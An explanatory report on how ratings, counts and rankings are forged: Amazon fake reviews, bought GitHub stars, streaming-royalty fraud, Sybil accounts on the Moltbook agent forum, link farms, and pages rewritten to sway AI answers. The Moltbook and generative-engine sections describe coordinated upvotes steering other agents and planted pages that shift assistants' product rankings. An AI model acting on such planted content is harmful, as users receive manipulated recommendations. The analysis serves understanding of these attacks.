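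Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li estimated the losses for Amazon, using the products from the Facebook groups and their close competitors. They distinguish two kinds of damage. Inflated ratings mislead the people who believe them (misinformation), and knowing that fakes exist makes shoppers discount honest ratings as well (mistrust).

To measure mistrust, Gandhi and colleagues showed 401 people Amazon product pages and asked how likely it was that each product's seller had bought reviews. The average answer was 42 percent for products with bought reviews and 39 percent for products without them. In a smaller follow-up, participants could also read the reviews, and the averages were 35.2 and 34.8 percent. People therefore knew that fake reviews were common but could hardly tell which products had them.

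The payment for accuracy gave participants a reason to exaggerate. A participant who answered x percent received x cents if the product had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if it had not. Somebody who thought the chance was 30 percent would earn 58 cents on average by saying 30, but 70 cents by saying zero. The median answers, 40 and 36 percent, suggest that many participants did not exploit this, but the incentive still makes the measure of mistrust less reliable.

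Gandhi and colleagues next built a model of demand in which a product's quality is the chance that a real buyer has a five-star experience. They estimate that this averages 0.41 for products with bought reviews and 0.64 for the others. If half the reviews of a product with quality 0.41 are fake, about 70 percent of its reviews will be positive, so it looks better than the average product without bought reviews. Shoppers in the model know roughly how common fakes are and estimate each product's quality from its reviews. The researchers then use weekly sales to estimate how much shoppers care about expected quality compared with price and search position.

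Gandhi and colleagues used this model to simulate a market with no fake reviews and full trust, then added misinformation and mistrust, separately and together. The table, calculated from their 2024 draft, shows how each case differs from the first market after all sellers have adjusted their prices.

| Simulated market | Buyers' welfare | Units sold by sellers who buy reviews | Units sold by honest sellers | Amazon's revenue |
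|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes, but shoppers trust ratings | −0.79% | +27.6% | −2.6% | +0.7% |
| No fakes, but shoppers suspect them | +0.15% | −3.0% | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Fakes and suspicion together | −0.68% | +25.4% | −4.1% | −1.0% |

Misinformation causes nearly all of the harm to buyers. Mistrust also leads shoppers to pick a slightly worse product or buy nothing, but these mistakes are mostly small. Because mistrust makes good and bad products look more alike, sellers have to compete harder on price, and in the simulation the benefit to buyers slightly outweighs the harm from those mistakes. With both misinformation and mistrust present, the typical seller of a product with fake reviews charges 23 cents more than in a market without them, and the typical honest seller charges 6 cents less. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* gives similar sales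 figures from the 2025 version, with sellers who buy reviews selling 27.2 percent more units and honest sellers 4.4 percent fewer.

The 2024 draft gives the average loss to a buyer as 15 cents in one place and 24 cents in another. Both figures are at most about 1 percent of the median price, compared with 12 percent in the British experiment. Much of the gap arises because fakes divert fewer buyers in the simulation. In the experiment, stars and text together moved about 12 shoppers in 100 to the worst product. In the simulation, sellers with fakes increase their share of units sold from 12.9 to 16.2 percent, so the fakes divert only about 3 purchases in 100.

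The two studies agree quite well on how strongly buyers react to ratings. Akesson and colleagues found that an extra star raised demand for the bad product by 38 percent. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that fakes inflate ratings by 0.7 stars on average. At the rate Akesson and colleagues found, that would mean about 27 percent more sales, close to the 25 percent in the simulation by Gandhi and colleagues. The 0.7 is much larger than the change He and colleagues saw because it covers all the fakes a product has accumulated, whereas they tracked the change around one campaign.

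### Why Amazon can lose by removing fakes quietly

Amazon takes a share of each sale, so it earns more when shoppers overestimate products and less when they are suspicious. The text of the 2024 draft describes a slight overall gain for Amazon from fake reviews, but its own figures, used for the table above, show a loss of about 1 percent. The later version, *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025), concludes that fakes "ultimately harm the platform".

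Amazon may still have little reason to delete fake reviews. If it removes every fake but shoppers don't notice, the market moves from the bottom row of the table to the middle one. Sales are no longer inflated, but shoppers still distrust the ratings, and Amazon's revenue falls by about 0.8 percent. If shoppers notice and trust the ratings again, its revenue rises by about 1.0 percent. Amazon currently removes fakes without shoppers noticing, according to UCLA Anderson Review. In the simulation, this policy leaves buyers better off than in any other market, so it is where their interests and Amazon's conflict most.

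Gandhi and colleagues infer that, in the short run, a platform would earn the most by advertising strict enforcement and removing only as many fakes as it must to be believed. The calculation leaves out the cost of enforcement and holds shoppers' suspicion fixed. Over time, shoppers who come across fewer bad products with excellent ratings should become less suspicious, and the platform would then regain the revenue it lost by removing fakes quietly.

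### Are fake reviews harmless advertising?

There is an argument that fake reviews can help good new products get started. People avoid products without reviews, and a product that nobody buys gets no reviews. A seller who knows that his new product is good can pay for a few reviews and expect real praise to follow. A seller with a bad product has less to gain, because real customers will soon expose it. The reasoning goes back to models of advertising by Nelson in 1970 and by Milgrom and Roberts in 1986, in which better firms advertise more because they expect customers to return. *Fake Persuasion*, by Glazer, Herrera and Perry, offers weaker reassurance. In its model, fakers do shift opinion, but the public keeps learning about the product as long as some reviews are honest.

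The evidence from products in the Facebook groups is mostly against the advertising argument. If that argument were right, ratings would stay high after a seller stopped paying. Sherry He and colleagues found that they fell, and that one-star reviews increased most for young products, which the argument should fit best. New products with few reviews gained more sales at first, but lost them in much the same way. Many of the sellers didn't need help getting started, since their products already had plenty of reviews and slightly higher ratings than comparable ones. These are averages, so some sellers of good products may still have bought reviews and kept their customers happy.

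Gandhi and colleagues estimate that most sellers who bought fake reviews would recover the cost of their first one within a few quarters, while about half of honest sellers would not recover it within two years if they bought one. These estimates leave out the risk of punishment. They suggest that worse products gain more from fake reviews, whereas Dellarocas's result requires better products to gain more if manipulation is to make ratings more informative.

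The experiment by Akesson and colleagues cannot settle the question, because they chose to put the fake reviews on the worst product. If they had put them on the Best Buy, the fake reviews might have improved people's choices.

The best evidence for the milder view comes from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Gandhi and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Li, Tadelis and Zhou found that high-quality sellers were the ones who chose to offer rewards for reviews, and that the market worked better as a result. But these rewards normally don't depend on the rating, so a seller who offers them for a bad product risks paying for criticism, while a seller who gives refunds only for five-star reviews does not.

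### The fakes that nobody identified

All these findings concern fakes that researchers could recognise or made themselves. He and colleagues observed only sellers who recruited in groups that outsiders could find, and almost none of these sellers were well-known brands. Sellers who recruit through private contacts may be more careful, and their products may be better. If so, the advertising argument could be right about them, and these data would not show it.

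Undetected fake reviews also distort the comparisons. Some competitors that Gandhi and colleagues count as honest may have bought reviews elsewhere. Their ratings would then be inflated too, and the simulated market without fake reviews would still contain some, so the true losses could be larger than estimated.

The gap between 0.41 and 0.64 could also be exaggerated, because Gandhi and colleagues could not see which reviews were fake, even for products known to buy them. They labelled a reviewer as fake if she had given five stars to more than one product that an algorithm classified as buying reviews. An honest customer who liked two such products would get the same label, and removing her five-star reviews makes those products look worse than they are. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since labelled reviewers wrote only 0.6 percent of the reviews of honest products.

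Other researchers have used rougher proxies for fake reviews. Luca and Zervas used reviews that Yelp's filter had rejected and found more of them for restaurants with low ratings. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, a working paper on platforms' summaries of customer reviews, uses low credibility grades from the site RateBud as one sign of manipulation.

This problem most affects estimates of how common fake reviews are. Akesson and colleagues cite an examination of 720 million Amazon reviews that classed about 42 percent as fake or unreliable, but that figure depends on how the examiner defined and detected unreliability. In Gandhi and colleagues' data, 19 percent of the products had paid reviews, but that figure is not an estimate for Amazon as a whole because they built the sample around products from the Facebook groups.

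## How are counts of stars, streams and users inflated?

To inflate a count, a forger only has to press a button from one more account, whereas forging a review means choosing a rating, writing something plausible and, on Amazon, buying the product. A star on a software project, a play of a song or a new user has no text for a reader to doubt, so the only evidence that it is fake is which account produced it and when.

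Counts are also easier to inflate than average ratings. Each further rise in an average takes more forged reviews than the last, whereas every forged play adds the same amount to a total. Honest people can't lower a count either. A disappointed diner can lower a restaurant's average with a one-star review, but someone who dislikes a song can only stop playing it.

What a forger gains depends on how people use the count. Some counts help the forger only if people believe them, such as a project's stars or the trading volume of an asset, which traders can inflate by selling to themselves. Sensible readers believe these counts less as forging gets easier. Other counts directly determine payments, as when a streaming service converts plays into royalties. The royalty formula gives each play full weight however common fraud becomes.

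### Stars for sale on GitHub

GitHub is the main website where programmers develop open-source software, in projects called repositories. Any user can star a repository to bookmark it or show appreciation. Developers consult star counts when choosing software, and some investors do so when judging start-ups, although these counts correlate only moderately with actual use. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100, from about ten cents each. Some users also trade stars, and at least one company has offered gifts in exchange for them.

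In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched the public record of GitHub activity for fake stars. The latest version, published in 2026, covers July 2019 to December 2024, when users gave 326 million stars. Their program, StarScout, relies on the fact that merchants who sell stars must deliver them on time from accounts they control. This leaves merchants little choice but to use throwaway accounts or reuse the same accounts for one customer after another.

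StarScout flags an account as a likely throwaway if it has starred a single repository and done at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. To find reused accounts, it looks for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within a 30-day period. Ordinary fans may discover one new project in the same month, but they are unlikely to do so with ten. Facebook had already used the underlying algorithm to catch fake likes.

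The search found 6.0 million suspected stars, most of them from lockstep groups, in 26,254 repositories. Many of those repositories had probably bought nothing, because merchants' accounts also star popular projects, apparently to look normal. Hao He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where suspected stars numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of all stars in at least one month, and also made up more than a tenth of the all-time total. This left 3.81 million suspected stars from 301,000 accounts in 18,617 repositories, or about 200 per repository. The six million in the paper's title is the count before this filter.

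The smaller figure is about 1 percent of all the stars given in the period, but a project doesn't need many stars to look popular. In July 2024, the worst month, the researchers found suspected campaigns in one in six of the repositories that received at least 50 stars.

### Missed fakes and false alarms

Hao He and colleagues tested how much StarScout misses by running it on a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. It found 81 percent of the campaign's 847 repositories and 76 percent of its 15,672 accounts. It may well do worse with real people who star a project for a gift, since they don't have to act together again. It also ignores purchases of fewer than 50 stars, and at least one merchant sells batches that small.

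False alarms are harder to measure because nobody can tell from a star alone whether it is genuine. The researchers instead checked how many of the suspected projects and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub, which removes malicious ones when it finds them.

| Share no longer on GitHub | Random comparison | Any suspected stars | In a suspected campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 5% | 70% | 90% |
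| Accounts | 4% | 19% | 57% |

The low figure of 19 percent suggests that the two patterns alone catch many innocent users, such as people who signed up to star a friend's project and never came back. The filter helps a great deal, but deletion shows mainly that a project was harmful or that its owner removed it, and only indirectly that its stars were fake. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the start-ups and research projects among the suspects bought stars, because most would have stayed online either way. The researchers note that even with 99 percent precision they would wrongly suspect about 180 repositories, and they avoid naming any that are not obviously malicious.

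### What the stars were for

Most of the campaigns seem to have promoted malware. The deleted repositories can no longer be read, but their names often contain words like "crack", "cheat" and "wallet", and they resemble surviving projects that pose as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots and infect the computers of people who download them. One repository that the researchers caught before it was deleted was presented as a blockchain application. It had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect, and its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. Another looked like a harmless machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a malicious link.

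Of the repositories, 1,783 were still online. The researchers read all those that had been on GitHub's Trending page or were linked to published software packages, and a random sample of the others. In that sample, 31 percent were spam or phishing. The rest included tutorials, blockchain projects, general tools and many AI projects, some attached to academic papers or start-up products.

There is little evidence that the stars brought in real users. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories are known to have reached the Trending page, though the archive of that page covers just five programming languages. Another 229 were linked to software packages, but about 70 percent of those packages had no other package depending on them.

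Hao He and colleagues also tracked repositories month by month and compared each with its own past. A 1 percent increase in suspected fake stars was followed by 0.07 percent more real stars the next month and 0.03 percent more the month after. A 1 percent increase in real stars was followed by 0.36 and 0.15 percent more. For a project that normally gains 40 real stars a month, buying 200 fake stars instead of 100 would be followed by about two extra real stars the next month. Fake stars from more than two months earlier were associated with fewer new real ones. The researchers conclude that bought stars attract attention for less than two months. Amazon ratings similarly fell soon after sellers stopped paying.

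The first month's gain appears in every version of the researchers' model, but the second month's is not statistically significant in versions that look back four or more months. Even the first month's gain could be partly false, because the model counts a star as real if StarScout did not flag it. If a merchant's delivery runs into the next month and StarScout misses some of those fake stars, they add to the apparent gain. The later decline may not be caused by the fake stars either, since, as the researchers say, an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and run a project that few people like.

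The results also come only from projects that lasted. About 84 percent of the repositories in suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days, too short for a model that uses several months of data. Someone spreading malware only needs a few people to trust the star count long enough to download a file, and the study's data can't show how often that happened.

### Billions of plays without a listener

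A streaming service generally pays a fixed percentage of its revenue into a pool, which rights holders share in proportion to plays. Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play songs 200 million times, so each play earns half a cent. If a forger adds 50 million plays, the rate falls to 0.4 cents and he collects $200,000. The service still pays out $1 million, so the immediate losers are other musicians.

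Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, inflated the stream counts of his own songs from 2017 to 2024. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how. He bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to open streaming accounts under invented names, as many as 10,000 at a time. He put them on family plans, which cost less per person, and paid with debit cards in the names of supposed employees. Software on rented cloud computers then played his songs around the clock, through connections that hid the accounts' common origin.

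In October 2017, Smith emailed himself a calculation of his streaming income. He had 52 cloud accounts running 20 streaming accounts each, or 1,040 streaming accounts in all. Each streaming account could play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes nonstop. That made 661,440 plays a day and, at half a cent per play, about $1.2 million a year. At that rate, a single streaming account brought in about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs. This is possible because the royalty pool is divided by plays, so one account can direct much more money than it pays in.

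Spreading plays over many accounts kept each listener from standing out, but Smith also needed more songs, because services took down songs with suspicious totals. The same daily plays would come to about 66,000 per song across ten songs, but fewer than seven per song across 100,000. "We need to get a TON of songs fast", Smith wrote to two associates in December 2018. By then he was working with the head of an AI music company, who agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15 percent of the revenue from them, whichever was greater. Smith gave the songs random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as "Calm Baseball", so that the catalogue appeared to belong to thousands of unrelated musicians.

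NDTV Profit's *The $8 Million Beat* reports that, according to prosecutors, his songs received 80.9 million plays through YouTube Music family plans in April 2023, while Taylor Swift's entire catalogue received 9.3 million. About 4,200 accounts, each making 636 plays a day, would have been enough to produce his total.

By then, a distributor had warned Smith twice in 2018, a streaming service had accused him of fraud in March 2019, and the organisation that distributes certain songwriting royalties in the United States had stopped paying him in spring 2023. Each time, he or his representatives denied any fraud, and in 2019 and 2023 they also demanded proof. Fraud may be hard to prove from play counts alone, much as StarScout's findings are too weak on their own to justify closing an account.

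The indictment alleged more than $10 million in royalties, and Smith boasted in February 2024 of $12 million from over four billion plays. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries at most five years in prison (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). On 6 October 2026, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison and two years of supervised release. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) describes the case as the first federal criminal case of its kind. Prosecutors had asked for 46 months, according to MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about*. Smith must also forfeit $8,091,843.64, which is roughly what prosecutors now say he took, so any deterrent has to come mostly from the prison term.

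In a 2024 statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify*, the company said it lost only about $60,000, or 0.6 percent of the alleged $10 million, although it typically accounts for around half of all streams. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed the figure. If it is right, Spotify's checks worked, but this may be partly because they drove Smith to other services. At least one news outlet has identified Spotify as the service that accused him in 2019, and he went on collecting royalties from others for years. Music Business Worldwide also cites an estimate that streaming fraud takes about $2 billion a year from artists, but this comes from Beatdapp, a company that sells fraud detection, and is best treated with caution.

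### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, programs that can act online on a person's behalf. It opened in late January 2026 and within days reported 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz, a cloud-security company, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site's database was open to anyone and listed only about 17,000 human owners, one for every 88 agents.

Moltbook set no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could add millions of them. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* (2026) reports that Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, said he had registered 500,000 accounts himself using a single agent. If his test accounts were still in the total, they made up a third of it. The site's own count nevertheless passed 1.6 million later that week, according to Fortune (2026).

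The ratio of 88 agents per owner is an average, so a typical owner did not necessarily run that many. Without Nagli's half million it would be about 59, and some of the rest may have been registrations that no owner ever claimed. Running several agents is not dishonest, and 1.5 million may have been an accurate count of registrations. But it misled people who took it for the number of independent participants, and under that reading the surplus accounts were Sybil identities. Some of the participants may have been people rather than machines, because the site had no way to check whether an AI or a person had written a post.

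Inflated counts can also sway other agents. The Decoder describes an experiment in which researchers easily got around Moltbook's rule of one agent per person, opened several accounts and used coordinated upvotes to make their posts visible. Other agents began repeating the content, and hundreds of them fetched material from outside the site. The researchers had also worded their posts to appeal to agents, so the upvotes don't fully explain the effect.

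## How are search rankings and AI answers manipulated through the pages they read?

A search engine cannot observe how good a page is, so it relies on records that other people leave on the web. Google built its early success on PageRank, which treats a link to a page as a vote for it. *Ranking pages and the topology of the web* (2011) explains that a vote counts for more when it comes from a page that has many votes itself. By convention, a link means that somebody thought the other page worth visiting, but anyone who can publish a page can also link to their own pages.

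To see what the formula computes, imagine a reader who wanders the web forever. With probability c, usually 0.85, she follows a random link on the page in front of her. Otherwise she jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank r(p) is the share of her time that she spends on it:

r(p) = c · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − c)/N

The sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on q, and N is the number of pages on the web. The average page scores 1/N. Forgers can exploit the last term because every page receives it, even if no other page links to it.

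### A thousand pages with one purpose

A link farm is a group of pages that one party builds to raise the rank of a target page. Suppose that k farm pages link only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and nobody else links to any of them. If the target scores t and each farm page scores b, the formula gives:

b = c·t/k + (1 − c)/N

t = c·k·b + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second gives t(1 − c²) = (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N, and therefore:

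t = (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N)

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, give this result and prove that no other arrangement of the same pages would give the target a higher score. Each extra farm page adds c/(1 + c), or about 0.46, of an average page's score, so 1,000 pages raise the target's score to about 460 times the average.

The farm concentrates rank on the target without creating any. Its 1,001 pages together score 1,001 times the average, just as 1,001 ordinary pages would, but the target alone scores 460 times the average. Much of that score comes from the target's links back to the farm, which return the imaginary reader to pages that lead only to the target. If the target linked to outside pages instead, it would score only about 128 times the average.

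Spammers can raise their scores further by cooperating. If the owners of two such farms make their target pages link only to each other, each target's score rises from 460 to 851 times the average, because neither target passes any of its score back to the farm pages, which don't need to rank.

The target's score grows in proportion to the size of the farm, and the spammer needs money for domain names and hosting, as well as time. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) used an index of 31 million sites, in which the 86 highest-ranked sites held 5 percent of all PageRank, or about 18,000 times the average each. By the formula, a target would need about 39,000 farm sites to match one of them. But search engines combine PageRank with other evidence, such as the words on a page, so the target only has to beat the pages that suit the same query.

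One link from an important page can raise the target's score as much as hundreds of farm pages. If a page with 1,000 times the average score has ten links and one of them points to the target, that link adds as much as 667 farm pages.

### Trust that starts from 178 sites

TrustRank changes only the last term of the formula. It divides the total among a short list of seed pages that a person has vetted, instead of giving every page the same (1 − c)/N. Other pages can score only through chains of links that start at the seeds, and less trust arrives at each step. A farm that no trusted page links to scores zero, however many pages its owner adds.

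Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the idea on the August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista. They wanted seed sites whose links led to many other sites, but many of the top candidates were spam, partly because some spammers had copied an entire web directory. The researchers dropped sites that no major directory listed and examined 1,250 of the rest by hand. They kept 178, each run by an identifiable body such as a university, government office or company.

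They then sorted all the sites into 20 tiers, each holding a twentieth of total PageRank, and judged 50 sites from each. Of the 748 sites they could use, 135 were spam. Spam made up almost a fifth of the second-highest PageRank tier and half of the ninth and tenth. When they ranked sites by TrustRank instead, the top five tiers contained almost no spam. The lead author judged the sites himself, which could have biased the result, although he had first watched search-company experts at work.

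TrustRank gives obscure honest sites low scores. In the sample, 45 percent of the good sites fell below the top ten tiers. More than a third of all sites in the index had no incoming links and scored zero, so TrustRank could not distinguish a new honest site from a new link farm.

TrustRank also assumes that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Spammers can get around this by posting links on open message boards, or by attracting links to pages that offer something useful, such as copies of software manuals, but also contain hidden links to spam. They can also buy links from the owners of trusted sites, which become more valuable because TrustRank devalues farm pages. A farm can still help, because links back and forth between its pages and the target can multiply any trust that reaches the target by up to 3.6 times.

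Renting space on a trusted site may be simpler. If a search engine scores whole sites, as the AltaVista experiment did, a page in a rented section gets the site's score. Fortune (2024) describes "SEO parasites" that exploit legitimate websites (SEO, or search engine optimization, is the business of getting pages ranked higher). The incentive is the commission a site earns when a reader follows an affiliate link and buys something.

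### Searching for the best anvil

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, measured how much low-quality content of this kind appears in search results for product reviews. They ran 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They saved the top 20 results in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a simple research engine that matches words in a collection of 200 million popular pages.

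Affiliate links appeared on 29 percent of the pages from Startpage, which serves Google's results, 42 percent from Bing and 18 percent from ChatNoir, but on only 2.35 percent of the pages in ChatNoir's collection. The commercial engines' higher shares are partly explained by their returning more reviews, which the queries were meant to find. The ratio of affiliate pages to review pages was 0.54 for Startpage, 0.71 for Bing and 0.46 for ChatNoir. On this rough measure, Bing was much worse than ChatNoir, and Google was only slightly worse.

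Honest reviews can contain affiliate links, so Bevendorff and colleagues also labelled the most frequent sites by hand. Of 45 such sites in the Startpage results, four were spam and seven were "review farms", which publish shallow product lists in bulk. On Bing, 14 of 62 were spam. Some sites exploited a reputation that others had built: some review farms occupied subdomains of reputable sites, and some spam sites had probably taken over domains that the previous owners had sold or lost to hijackers.

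Google changed its ranking system several times during the year. Spam sites often disappeared from the results within two weeks of a change, but pages with many affiliate links gradually returned until Google made another. By the end of the year, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam. On Bing, the number of affiliate links on the pages that had the most fell by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023. But the text of the results became more repetitive on all the engines, so the pages were not clearly better even with less spam.

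The findings cover only product reviews, where commissions give people an unusually strong reason to manipulate rankings. The data end in September 2023, too early to show how later policies or the spread of AI-written pages affected the results. The findings also don't separate forged inputs, such as a page with made-up tests of 20 anvils, from true but shallow ones, such as a thin list of real anvils that may just be good at satisfying the ranking formula. The researchers could not tell whether networks of fake links had helped the spam sites.

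### Pages rewritten for an AI reader

Search engines and AI assistants now often write an answer from a handful of pages instead of listing links. Those pages can differ from the ones that rank highest in the ordinary results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that nearly 30 percent of the sites cited in Google's AI-written summaries did not appear on the accompanying first page of results. Even without manipulation, 11 percent of the claims they checked had no support in the cited pages.

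In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) called rewriting pages to feature more in AI answers "generative engine optimization". For each query, they gave an older model, GPT-3.5, the text of the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to earlier sentences. The best methods increased this share by up to 40 percent.

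*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, explains that figure. An unaltered page accounted for 19.3 percent of the answer on average, and a page with added quotations for 27.2 percent. The five pages' shares always sum to 100 percent, so one page's gain is a loss for the others. Adding a real statistic makes a page more informative, but the experiment did not require the additions to be true, and an invented statistic is a forged input.

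The experiment also started with the page already among the five. Normally, the system must first decide to search, then find the page, then use it, so the chance of a citation is a product of three probabilities:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search) × Pr(found | search) × Pr(cited | found)

In an audit that Martinez cites, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8 percent of runs. If it searches in 42 percent of runs, finds a given page in a tenth of those searches and cites it in half of those cases, the page is cited in 2.1 percent of answers. Rewriting the page so that it is cited in 70 percent of the cases where it is found, instead of 50 percent, would raise that share only to 2.9 percent.

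Rewriting can also make a page harder to find. SAGEO Arena, a 2026 experiment in the survey, included the search step and covered 171,003 documents. Rewriting the main text of pages reduced their presence among the top 20 results by about 9 percent and their citations in the final answers by 6 percent. General-purpose rewriting methods also did poorly in C-SEO Bench, a 2025 test in which only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant gain. Moving a page higher in the material the model received mattered more than most rewrites.

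Deliberate attacks can have larger effects. Martinez reports that in a 2025 study by Nestaas and colleagues, pages designed to manipulate the model's preferences raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34 to 59.4 percent. The commercial systems in that study have since changed. Factual claims may be vulnerable too. When sources disagreed in a 2024 experiment by Wan and colleagues, how directly a page addressed the question influenced models more than signs of credibility such as scientific references, so a planted page may not need to look authoritative.

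### Eighty invented brands

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting product text on public web pages changes how an AI assistant ranks the products. They invented 80 brands in obscure product categories and gave each brand six products with identical specifications. One product kept its original description and seven customer reviews, and each of the other five used text from a different rewriting method. For each brand, they gave the assistant the six links and asked it to rank the products. If the text made no difference, each version would come first for about 17 percent of the brands.

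The table shows how often three of the versions came first when all six products had the same price. CORE is an automated method that keeps revising a text in response to the rankings it receives.

| Assistant | Original text | Added statistics | CORE | CORE, under two fixed link orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 73.8% and 93.8% |
| Grok | 0% | 11.3% | 65.0% | 37.5% and 50.0% |
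| Gemini | 11.3% | 0% | 82.5% | 23.8% and 28.8% |
| Claude (given the text, not links) | 53.8% | 1.3% | 0% | – |

The methods reworded the customer reviews as well as the sellers' descriptions, but kept the reviewers' names and ratings. A seller who did this to real reviews would be forging them.

All 80 descriptions in the version with added statistics contained numbers that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". This version seldom came first, but its average position on ChatGPT was 3.1, compared with 5.9 for the original. Another method, E-GEO, reached 2.4 with unsupported numbers in only two of its 80 descriptions, so a seller can rise in the rankings without inventing figures.

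Kong and colleagues also used a program that flags unsupported numbers. When they moved the flagged products to the bottom of ChatGPT's rankings, the version with added statistics never came first, but CORE's share rose from 82.5 to 86.3 percent. The program does not check claims without numbers, and it needs a trusted specification, which a search engine often lacks.

CORE's success calls for some caution because three of the researchers had helped to devise it, and they tuned some of its texts with ChatGPT's own rankings before the final test. Its results on Gemini were also unstable. CORE came first for 82.5 percent of brands when the researchers shuffled the links, but for less than 30 percent when they fixed the order, whether its link was at the front or the back. Claude almost always ranked CORE last, so a text that works on one assistant can fail badly on another.

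### Does one planted page count for more?

Once an AI system has read a planted page, that page probably affects its answer far more than a single forged link affects a search ranking. In a ranking built from links, each additional link-farm page raises its target's score by 0.46 of an average page's score, or by nothing under TrustRank. If an AI answer draws on five pages, each supplies about a fifth of the text, and a rewritten page can supply more than a quarter.

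But the system has to find the page first, and it may do so with a ranking that depends on many links. In the experiment with invented brands, the researchers gave the assistants the links, so they did not have to search. Being found seems difficult even for real companies. In a study of 112 start-ups that Martinez cites, ChatGPT recognised 99.4 percent of the products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3 percent of its answers to general queries. None of the 45 studies in the survey showed that any technique reliably makes pages easier to find across platforms and over time.

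Forgers can improve their chances by choosing questions that few pages address. A page about the "active-layer thaw-bed planter", one of the invented categories, may face almost no competition. The risk is therefore probably greatest for obscure products and little-known companies. On popular questions, a planted page competes with many others and may not keep its place for long. According to an audit in Martinez, only 18 percent of the pages behind Google's AI summaries were the same two months later, compared with 45 percent for ordinary Google results.

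A forger can also plant several pages under different names, which is a Sybil attack. If a system reads five pages to produce an answer, three planted ones are a majority. By contrast, a spammer in 2003 needed about 39,000 link-farm sites to match the top of the PageRank list.

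## How can a metric mislead when every record in it is true?

Planted pages, bot plays and bought stars are false records that an investigator can hope to find and remove, but filtering misleads by hiding some of the true records, so there are no false ones to find. A clinic that has treated 100 patients can publish the results of the 50 who did best, and every published result will be correct. Hiding bad results often works in practice, although a well-known argument in economics implies that it is pointless because readers will assume the worst about whatever they can't see. The way this argument fails shows what a remedy has to provide.

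### Why silence ought to give a seller away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. Suppose ten clinics have success rates of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 percent. Each clinic can publish its rate or withhold it, but it can't publish a false one. Patients know all this, but not which clinic has which rate.

If no clinic published its rate, patients would expect each one to have the average rate, 55 percent. The clinics at 60 percent and above therefore gain by publishing. Once they do, patients know that the silent clinics have rates between 10 and 50 percent, or 30 on average, so the clinics at 40 and 50 publish too. The average among the silent clinics drops to 20, so the clinic at 30 publishes. The average then drops to 15, so the clinic at 20 publishes. Only the clinic at 10 percent is still silent, and patients can infer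 its rate.

The argument assumes that publishing costs nothing and that nobody can lie about a rate. It also assumes that patients know every clinic has a rate to publish, and that they work out what it means when a clinic doesn't publish one.

In 1985, Ronald Dye examined what happens when readers don't know whether a seller has any data. Suppose that success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, that a share p of clinics have counted their results, and that the rest honestly don't know. A clinic that knows its rate publishes it only if it is higher than t, the rate patients expect from a silent clinic. That expectation has to average the clinics with no data, whose mean rate is ½, and the clinics that are hiding something, whose mean rate is t/2:

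t = [(1 − p)·½ + p·t·(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

The solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Share of clinics that know their rate | Rate below which they keep quiet |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 96% | 17% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

Even a small doubt about whether the data exist protects the worst clinics. If 75 percent of clinics know their rates, half of those that publish nothing are hiding low rates, and the other half have never measured theirs. Patients who reason correctly expect a rate of 33 percent from a clinic that publishes nothing. They are right on average, but they can't tell the two groups apart. Patients who look only at the published rates see an average of 67 percent, although the average across all clinics is 50 percent.

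Hiding a bad result also helps if some readers never think about what is missing. Suppose all clinics know their rates, but a share λ of patients assume that a silent clinic is average. Clinics with a rate below λ/(1 + λ) then stay silent. That is the worst sixth of clinics if one patient in five makes this assumption, and the worst third if half of patients do.

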